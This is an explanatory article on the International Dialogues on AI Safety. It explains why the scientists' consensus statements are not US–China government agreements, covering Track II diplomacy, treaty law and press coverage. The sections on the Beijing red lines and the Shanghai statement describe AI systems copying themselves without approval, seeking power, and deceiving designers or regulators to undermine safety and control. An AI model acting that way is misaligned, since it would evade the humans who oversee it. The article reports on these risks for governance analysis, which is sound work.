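# The International Dialogues on AI Safety: scientists' statements mistaken for US–China government agreements

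## What the dialogues are and what their five statements say

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which scientists from China, the West and elsewhere write joint statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The participants sign these statements, which are recommendations addressed mainly to governments and AI developers. Readers sometimes mistake them for agreements between the United States and China, but neither government is a party to any of them.

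Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where he teaches. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The research non-profit FAR.AI organised the event and set out its purpose in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. The participants were to build a shared understanding of the risks, "inform intergovernmental processes" and prepare for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.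 The aim of informing those processes implies that the dialogue was separate from them.

### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part, and Track I means official talks between governments. American and Chinese officials held Track I talks on AI in May 2024, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round when Trump visited Beijing two years later. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, recounts both events in an essay on the official dialogue, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026).

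In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials take part alongside private experts, but the talks remain unofficial. In a typical case, a think tank would invite a diplomat and a ministry's technology adviser to a closed workshop with professors and company engineers. The officials can try out ideas or take them back to their governments, but they don't negotiate.

Track II dialogues are talks among private individuals who cannot commit their governments. Xiao's centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of these talks on AI and international security since October 2019. The talks have produced interim research reports and three reports on AI terminology from each side, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). This work helps each side understand the other's terms, but no ministry has to act on it.

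IDAIS is a Track II dialogue. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) defines Track II as "unofficial dialogue between non-state actors from different countries" and gives IDAIS as an example. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the first two IDAIS statements among joint texts, several of which came from summits or Track II dialogues. The Track II label fits the drafting of the statements better than the whole programme, because officials have joined the scientists for part of some meetings.

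### Who organises the meetings, and how they run

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the Oxford meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the non-profit that now organises the series. SAIF began as a "fiscally sponsored project", which means that it operated under FAR.AI's legal and financial structure. FAR.AI says in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that SAIF became independent in the second half of 2024. This seems to have happened after the third meeting, since FAR.AI still called SAIF its own project in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* on 15 September 2024. A different partner institution, or pair of institutions, has co-hosted each meeting.

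Heide also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such events. Its advice is based on comparable past events and the literature on Track II diplomacy. It came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement.

The second meeting, in Beijing, followed the usual sequence. On the first day, the scientists and some governance experts compared research agendas and possible forms of regulation, and ended with a consensus statement, the text that participants in a dialogue draft and sign. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' description of a private conversation.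 FAR.AI named none of the officials and reported no promise from them.

In Venice the participants again spent the first part of the meeting on the text. They then presented it to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. In Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives after the technical discussions. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a report from Yao's institute, describes three days of drafting and signing in London and mentions no session with officials. In the meetings with officials that the organisers do describe, the officials received a text the scientists had already written, whereas negotiators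 at a Track I meeting would have worked on the wording themselves.

### The five meetings

Published dates conflict for two of the meetings. FAR.AI and IDAIS both list Oxford under 31 October 2023, but CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dated the same day, places the meeting "earlier this month", so 31 October is the date of the announcement, which came after the meeting. For Venice, FAR.AI's press release gives 6–8 September 2024, while its list of events and the IDAIS website give 5–8 September. The press release and the website both describe a three-day programme, so the longer range may include a day for arrivals.

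| Meeting | Place and date | Hosts | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks from advanced AI in general | Registration and audits of powerful models; a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing | Aman Summer Palace, 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Limits on AI development | Five red lines and a plan to enforce them |
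| Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci, 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | Enforcement of the red lines | Emergency agreements, safety assurance, research on verification |
| Shanghai | Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research |
| London | Royal Society, 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Hardened infrastructure, testing before release, access controls, screening of DNA orders |

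### Oxford and Beijing: from the idea of red lines to a list

Days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Oxford signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to monitor large data centres, make developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) submit to independent audits, and require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to define red lines, which are things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. Under their proposal, any system that crossed a red line would face immediate shutdown, along with all its copies. The signatories did not say what the red lines should be. They did say that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and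 that public agencies should support academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

Five months later the Beijing participants drew up a list. The five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are these:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. An AI system must lack the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban extends from exact copies to "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".
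- Power seeking. A system must not "take actions to unduly increase" its own power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and none should "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".
- Cyberattacks. Systems must be incapable of "autonomously" carrying out cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
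- Deception. No system may have the capacity to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is "to cross any of the preceding red lines".

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it. A regulator could not apply it as it stands, because it sets no thresholds for "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The signatories knew this and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines, meaning to make them measurable by testers, before any system comes close to crossing one. This is difficult partly because the rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern abilities, and a failed attempt to draw out an ability does not prove that the system lacks it. The rule on power seeking concerns actions, which an observer might catch.

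To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that each country register models and training runs above set thresholds of capability or of compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Access to world markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met a global standard. Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems stay inside the lines. The signatories repeated the request for a third of research budgets. They cited as a precedent the cooperation between scientists and governments that helped to avert nuclear war.

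### Venice: how states might enforce the lines

The Venice participants addressed enforcement in more detail, and their statement focuses more on institutions than the other early texts. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to cooperate on AI safety and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities, and they made three proposals.

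Under the heading "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", the scientists suggested an international body where national AI safety authorities would meet. The authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, drawing up contingency plans and setting "tripwires" (warning signs fixed in advance). The heading refers to agreements the scientists wanted states to conclude in future, and they wrote only that the international community "should consider" setting up such processes.

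Under the "Safety Assurance Framework", regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might cross or come near a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Before releasing a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They borrowed the idea from other fields of engineering where failures kill people. They thought testing alone was too coarse to give any guarantee, so independent auditors would check the developer's claims and monitoring would continue after release. States could also require outside experts to approve further training of models past the thresholds.

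"Independent Global AI Safety and Verification Research" addresses states' need to check what developers report about their models and, eventually, what other states report about their own compliance. The statement mentions independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail and mechanisms built into AI chips. Any real agreement between rival powers would depend heavily on such methods, and the signatories argued that trusted verification had allowed states to make specific commitments in earlier periods of tension. Nobody would believe the results unless several countries developed and stress-tested the methods together. The signatories were vaguer about funding than their predecessors, replacing the earlier figure of a third with "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development.

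### Shanghai: deception as a present problem

The fourth meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the same city. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the meeting's statement, calls it the "Shanghai Consensus" in its newsletter's *Special Edition* (2025). The newsletter notes that earlier statements placed the dangers largely in the future, whereas in this one the signatories wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their makers' efforts at safety and control, and gave examples.

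They called on developers of frontier systems to give assurance of safety through rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They also called on the international community to set global red lines for behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Finally, they called on funders to invest in "safe-by-design" research, which aims at systems that are safe from the outset, without safeguards added later.

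Deception makes the first of these calls harder to meet, because a model that can mislead its evaluators may also pass their tests, and a developer could then offer assurance in good faith and be wrong. This is a good reason to pair testing with research into systems whose safety does not depend on detecting deception. The focus on behaviour also differs somewhat from the Beijing statement, in which three of the five red lines prohibited capabilities.

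### London: a one-year warning

In London the scientists turned from AI systems escaping control to people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories' central warning was that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would obtain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year of April 2026, by spring 2027. They counted individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies as non-state actors. They wrote that some frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and could finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks. They expected far more people to become able to attack hospitals, water supplies and power grids, and considered some damage likely whatever governments did.

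The signatories ask governments to harden critical infrastructure and build their own capacity to test what frontier models can do in an attack. They want governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release. They also ask developers to give vetted defenders early access to the strongest models, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them, and to verify the identity of other users.

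The second half of the statement covers biological misuse. Within two years, according to the statement, frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The evidence on amateurs was weaker, but as of mid-2025 AI could help them with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories asked governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders, and asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models. They conceded that filtering would slow the spread of such knowledge but not stop it.

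The stakes are given as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements name neither the United States nor China. The London signatories, however, wrote that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate, and recommended that states commit to preventing the attacks.

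## Who signed, and whether anyone is bound

In London the scientists recommended that states "commit to prevention efforts". Whether such a text amounts to an agreement between the United States and China depends on whether states agreed to it and whether it legally binds anyone. These are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. Governments often agree on texts that have no legal force, and two companies can sign an enforceable contract without any government taking part. Under the law of treaties, an IDAIS statement is neither agreed between states nor legally binding.

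### What makes a treaty binding

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which the United States signed but never ratified. But the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the Convention as a codification of customary international law, and custom generally binds states even if they have not joined a convention that restates it.

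Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written "international agreement concluded between States" that is "governed by international law". The definition applies to an agreement "whatever its particular designation", so states can make a treaty and call it a declaration. If they make clear that they intend no legal obligations, the text is a political commitment, even if they call it an agreement. The IDAIS texts are not treaties because no state concluded them, whether or not they are called "consensus statements".

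Article 7 sets out who can represent a state in concluding a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they are posted. Almost everyone else needs "full powers", a document in which the state names the person as its representative, unless the states concerned evidently meant to do without one. Under Article 8, a step towards concluding a treaty taken for a state by someone without this authority is "without legal effect unless afterwards confirmed by that State".

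A state must also consent to be bound. Signature is enough if the states intended it to be. Otherwise, consent comes later, usually by ratification. The European Union, which can make treaties although it is not a state, signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024 but did not ratify it until 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The database lists Canada and Japan as having signed in February 2025 and shows no ratification by either. Between signing and ratifying, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose (Article 18). Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and can't use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27).

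### Four kinds of text

| Kind of text | Example | Did states agree? | Does it bind them in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement | IDAIS Beijing statement, March 2024 | No; individuals signed | No |
| Declaration by governments | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes; 86 countries, including the US and China | No |
| Bilateral political commitment | US–China decision to start an AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes; two | No |
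| Treaty | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Yes; 29 at the first signing, including China but not the US | Yes, for states that have consented, once it is in force |

The New Delhi declaration, which closed an international AI summit in India, is the easiest of these to confuse with a binding agreement because both the United States and China signed it. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments and pointed instead to several voluntary initiatives. In the text published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the signatories call themselves "participants from countries and international organizations". The Vienna Convention uses the phrases "The States Parties to the present Convention" and "Have agreed as follows". Diplomats choose such wording carefully,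 so the difference suggests that the declaration isn't binding, but it isn't conclusive.

In September 2026, the US government said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to launch a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This is an agreement between the two governments, but a decision to hold talks is a political commitment that either can drop without breaking the law.

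By contrast, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and signed the agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in the city. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed "on behalf of the Chinese government", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). As foreign minister, he needed no special authorisation. The Vienna Convention expressly covers treaties that found intergovernmental organisations (Article 5).

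Five more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the signers, who include a transport minister, a minister of digital transformation, two ambassadors and a chargé d'affaires. Under Article 7, none of these offices is enough by itself to express a state's consent to a treaty, so the five governments must have either issued full powers or agreed with the others to do without them. Fudan calls the text a "Convention" in the headline and an "Agreement" in the article, which makes no legal difference.

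It is less clear whether the signatories were bound from the day they signed, which depends on the agreement's clauses on consent and entry into force. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says that signing made the 29 countries founding members and does not mention ratification. The organisation's stated aims are also broad: to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". They do not list things that AI systems must never do.

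This treaty is not a US–China agreement either. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founding members, and most of the others it lists are African and Asian countries. A week before the signing, American and Chinese officials set out rival approaches at a United Nations dialogue on AI.

### "We propose" and "States should agree"

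The IDAIS statements are worded as recommendations to governments rather than agreements between them. In Beijing the signatories wrote "we propose red lines in AI development". In Venice they wrote that "States should agree on technical and institutional measures" to prepare for advanced AI, which implies that states had not yet agreed on them. In London they wrote, "We recommend states recognise the common threat". The London signatories also asked for a "legal compact" on dangerous cyber capabilities, which suggests they did not think their own statement was one.

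In firmer language, IDAIS participants wrote in the Venice statement that developers of frontier AI "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines, and that states "must sufficiently resource AI Safety Institutes". Neither sentence created a treaty obligation, because that requires the consent of the state that bears it and no state had consented, though either could pass for a treaty clause if quoted alone. The word "must" expresses how strongly the scientists felt. Treaties also often contain clauses with "should", so the wording of a text is weaker evidence of whether it binds anyone than the identity of its signatories.

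### A developer that ignores the Beijing call

The Beijing signatories called for developers to "invest at least one third of their AI R&D budget in safety". To meet that call, a company that spends $6 billion a year on AI research and development, including $200 million on safety, would need to shift at least another $1.8 billion of that budget to safety.

A company that spends less than the recommended third on safety research has broken no agreement, because it never made one. The signatories addressed their call to developers in general, and that doesn't make any company a party to the statement. The statement sets no deadline, and it leaves each company to decide what counts as safety research. A company might reach a third on paper by including the staff who protect its servers from hackers, or the filters that stop a chatbot from swearing. The statement gives nobody the job of checking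 the accounts. If an outsider did work out the true figure, there would be no court or committee to take it to, and the company would face no penalty beyond criticism and possibly some embarrassment.

Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, but his signature does not bind the company. Chief executives can normally bind their companies by contract, but a contract requires a promise to someone, and Zhang signed an appeal. If Zhipu spent less than a third of its budget on safety, critics could fairly call him inconsistent, but they would have no contract to enforce.

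Governments could turn the request into law. A parliament could require developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, define what counts as safety spending, and have a regulator audit them. Several states could also conclude a treaty committing each to pass such a law, and a state that failed to do so would be accountable to the others. In either case, the obligation would come from the new law or treaty, and the Beijing statement itself would still not bind developers.

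### Signatories with official ties

The harder cases are people who have worked for governments or still do. IDAIS's signatory lists give each person's posts, but not always the ones they held when they signed, so the lists are only a rough guide to what someone was doing in 2023 or 2024. For example, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, is listed as a professor at Johns Hopkins University, but the account of the Beijing meeting on the same page calls her a University of Toronto professor.

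Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed in Venice. Both know many people in government, which is presumably one reason the organisers wanted them there. But the authority to represent a state under Article 7 belongs to the office, and officials lose it when they leave.

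Ong Chen Hui, another Venice signatory, is a clearer example of a serving official. IDAIS lists Ong as assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. It lists Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, as head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, along with his posts at a Singapore university. Neither job carries the power to conclude treaties. Even if Singapore had given one of them full powers, the signature would have committed only Singapore, not the United States or China.

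Karine Perset, who signed the Oxford statement, is listed as acting head of a division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that includes the United States but not China. Such organisations can make treaties, and the United Nations drew up a separate convention for those treaties in 1986. But the head of one division can't commit the OECD or its member states by signing a statement with a group of professors.

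Of the listed signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, probably have the closest ties to the Chinese state. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and IDAIS lists Wei as director of CAICT's AI institute. Their signatures are of interest because their views may well reach the ministry, but advising a ministry does not make someone a representative of the state. Neither does earning a state salary. Stuart Russell works at the University of California, Berkeley, which is a public university like Tsinghua, but he is not taken to be signing on California's behalf.

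Company staff signed too, including Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in Beijing; Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai; and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, who signed in Shanghai. Their signatures, like Zhang Peng's, are evidence of what they think and do not bind their employers.

IDAIS lists no signatory of the first four statements under a US federal post. The closest to an exception is Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who signed at Oxford. IDAIS gives only his university posts, but he was probably also a part-time member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. The board has no authority to make agreements with foreign governments.

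Many joint statements include a line saying that the signatories act in a personal capacity and that their affiliations are listed only for identification. The main texts of the Beijing, Venice and London statements have no such line. They don't legally need one, since under Article 8 an unauthorised signature has no effect on the state. But without it, readers who see names listed beside ministries, agencies and companies have to work out for themselves that the signatories were acting in a personal capacity.

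### Whether officials turn a meeting into Track 1.5

The signature of Ong, a serving official, gives the Venice meeting some claim to the Track 1.5 label. The case is weaker for Beijing and Shanghai, where officials saw the statements only after they were finished. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, treats the Oxford and Beijing statements as Track II work that can inform official talks. It dates the Oxford meeting to 18–20 October 2023.

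The labels are loose, and which one fits Venice is debatable, but the answer has little bearing on whether anyone is bound. Attending a Track 1.5 meeting doesn't give an official full powers to conclude a treaty, and a minister's warm reception of a text is not a means of consenting to one. If governments did send people with authority to negotiate an agreement, the talks would be Track I whatever the organisers called them. People who take part in unofficial talks make this distinction too. R. David Edelman has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) he and the host, Ryan Hass, discuss the prospects for renewed talks between governments as a separate matter.

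States could later copy the five red lines from this private text into a treaty word for word, and those lines would then bind the treaty's parties.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Several IDAIS signatories have asked governments to do something close to this. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. The signatories Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Ya-Qin Zhang, Mary Robinson and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, had all signed IDAIS statements before.

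The Global Call states that "an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines is necessary" and calls for the lines to be in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It does not say what the lines should be, so the Beijing statement, written 18 months earlier, is more specific on this point. The Global Call has the same legal standing as an IDAIS statement. Private individuals and organisations signed it, and its deadline binds no government.

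The Verge Today quotes the initiative as seeking an "international political agreement". This is easier to reach than a treaty, because governments can make a political commitment at a summit without parliamentary ratification. But it is somewhat at odds with the demand for robust enforcement, because a purely political agreement gives no state a legal claim against another that breaks it. Most enforcement would have to happen under each country's own laws.

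Transformer expected American opposition to block progress, and so far that prediction has held. At the New Delhi summit, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States still signed the summit declaration, a sign of how little it required. When the UN held its dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the United States took part at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In October, around 400 researchers were still calling for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). By early December, with less than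 four weeks to the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement on red lines that the Global Call asked for.

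## How a scientists' statement comes to look like a government deal

Few writers, if any, seem to have mistaken an IDAIS statement for a government agreement in print. Searches of English and Chinese news found no established outlet that reported one as a deal between the US and Chinese governments, and the main reports attribute the statements to scientists. How often people make the mistake on social media or in conversation is unknown. But the coverage contains smaller errors and ambiguous labels that could lead a reader to make the mistake even if no reporter made it.

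### How the press reported Beijing and Venice

The Financial Times' March 2024 article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* attributes the Beijing statement to "academics" and names four of them. It quotes Yoshua Bengio on the red lines "that governments around the world should impose", which makes it fairly clear that governments had not yet imposed them.

The New York Times' *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* reports that scientists signed the Venice statement and "proposed" that countries set up AI safety authorities. It describes Fu Ying and Mary Robinson as former officials, and mentions that some of the Chinese institutions involved are state-funded and advise the government. Gillian Hadfield, one of the signatories, asked the newspaper whom anyone would call if a model began to improve itself without human help, which suggests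 that governments had not just agreed on an answer. The article does not mention Ong Chen Hui, a serving Singaporean official who also signed.

In a Fortune report, *AI could soon be beyond our control*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) called the Venice text an "open letter". This is probably the most helpful label for it, since most readers know that an open letter binds nobody. The report wrongly dated the Beijing meeting to "last year"; it had taken place six months earlier. It also said that the scientists had praised a meeting in Geneva that May between "leaders from the U.S. and China". In the copy of the IDAIS Venice statement in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the scientists praise "two intergovernmental summits" and do not mention Geneva. AGORA carries a warning that its copies may lack footnotes, so the reporter could have found the Geneva talks in one.

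The closest example of someone mistaking the statement for a government agreement is a reader's comment on the technology site Slashdot. On 18 March 2024, Slashdot posted the opening paragraphs of the Financial Times report under the title *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, and about two dozen comments followed. One commenter argued that the only protection against AI cyberattacks was to build stronger systems. "Global pinky-swearing" would not help, and the attacks would succeed "no matter how many countries promise not to". No country had promised anything, since the statement was only a proposal from scientists. But the commenter may have meant a future promise between governments, so even this isn't a clear case. Another commenter did distinguish scientists from governments, guessing that if German and American scientists had jointly announced red lines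 for the atomic bomb in 1942, Hitler and Roosevelt would have responded "I don't give a damn".

### Country names in place of scientists

According to The New York Times, "Scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere" signed the Venice statement. Without the words "Scientists from", the sentence would mean that the countries themselves signed it. Someone who repeats the story from memory or shortens it for a headline can easily drop those words, because journalists routinely use a country's name to mean its government. Silicon UK's headline *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) is accurate only because it includes the word "researchers".

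The shortened version would also sound familiar, because a similar sentence was true of another text. In November 2023 Dewey Sim reported in the South China Morning Post that "China and the United States have signed an international pact on artificial intelligence". The pact was the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four months later newspapers carried another text about catastrophic risks from AI, again with Chinese and American signatures. A reader who remembered the first story had some reason to think the second text was a follow-up to the pact.

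### "Agree", "pledge", "declaration"

Some words describe both what scientists do and what governments do. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) reports that scientists met in Beijing "to agree on" red lines, which include "a ban on self-improving, self-duplicating AI". The scientists did agree with one another, but "ban" suggests that somebody with the power to forbid such systems had done so. It also overstates the proposal, which would allow an AI system to copy or improve itself with explicit human approval and assistance. The same summary calls the lines "proposed", so readers would be misled only if they read just part of it.

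The word "pledge" is further from the source. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and 20 other experts signed the Shanghai text, "a pledge to collaborate on mitigating AI risks". People who sign a pledge promise to do something themselves, but the Shanghai signatories mostly asked others to act, above all developers and the international community. For example, they wanted developers to tell governments about the risks when a model reaches a critical threshold, such as being able to help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. Pandaily correctly said that experts had signed the text, but was wrong to call it a pledge.

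Tsinghua University has used two names for the London text. On 27 May 2026 Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, published it as a 共识声明, or consensus statement. A week later Tsinghua IIIS, Andrew Yao's institute, announced that experts had signed the "IDAIS London Declaration", though it also used "consensus statement" in the body of the announcement. Many private groups call their texts declarations, but governments had already used the name for the texts they endorsed at Bletchley and New Delhi, so "London Declaration" sounds like the next in that series.

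The university's reports on Venice are clearer about authorship. The title of Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) begins by naming the people who made the appeal. The Chinese report, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), credits the consensus statement to the scientists at the meeting. It uses the verb 达成 ("to reach"), which Chinese writers also use for deals, but the subject of the sentence is "scientists", so readers are unlikely to mistake the statement for a government agreement.

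### What "enacted" means in AGORA

The most official-looking label comes from AGORA, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities built. Its entries for the IDAIS Beijing and Venice statements each describe the document as one that "has been enacted by a multinational initiative or organization". Most English speakers associate enacting with a legislature passing a bill, and a multinational organisation with a body like the United Nations.

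The Emerging Technology Observatory's codebook, *Documentation*, gives "enacted" a broader meaning, applying it to a document that has been "officially approved and finalized" and is in effect or soon will be. It defines the "authority" as whoever issued the document. Both definitions fit a statute better than a scientists' statement. The participants did approve and finalise their text, but it contained nothing that could take effect. AGORA lists the Beijing statement as both proposed and enacted on 11 March 2024, and the Venice statement as both on 8 September. A bill would normally have two different dates, so whoever entered the statements probably had only one date for each and used it in both fields. "Multinational initiative" is a fair description of IDAIS, whose participants come from several countries, but the category can also include bodies founded by states.

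Inclusion in the database does not imply legal force either. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues write in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that it covers "laws, regulations, standards, and similar instruments", and they count ethical and normative frameworks among the instruments. One screener decides whether a document belongs, and asks colleagues about difficult cases. Annotators then tag each document for features such as "incentives for compliance", a category that includes fines and subsidies. The Beijing statement has a tag in this category, presumably because it proposes that access to world markets should depend on an international audit. The scientists wanted states to create that incentive, and nobody can gain or lose anything under it today.

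The risk is greatest for people who use the data in bulk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort AGORA's documents into hard law, soft law and a residual category. Most were classified as hard law and concerned the United States, and 43% of the hard-law documents were enacted. Someone who filters the database for enacted documents will therefore find the two IDAIS statements in a list of mostly American legislation. Sorting by type of law would only partly clear up the confusion, because MIT's definition of soft law covers non-binding declarations and principles in general. The label would show that a text has no legal force, but not whether governments or professors wrote it.

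### Officials in the room

The Financial Times went furthest in describing who attended, reporting that the Beijing meeting "included officials from the Chinese government". It took this as "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". Tacit endorsement of the forum is plausible, since senior officials would hardly have met foreign scientists in their own capital if the government had objected. It is harder to show that the government endorsed the outcomes, because the participants finished their statement before presenting it to the officials. The best evidence that it did is the organisers' second-hand report that the officials were enthusiastic.

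One Slashdot commenter rejected the inference, writing that the officials' presence meant "we're watching". The commenter compared it to the Cold War, when the American and Soviet governments watched their physicists talk to each other without much liking it. The commenter was also guessing. But even if China had publicly endorsed every line of the statement, that would have been one government's opinion, and an agreement between the United States and China requires the consent of both governments.

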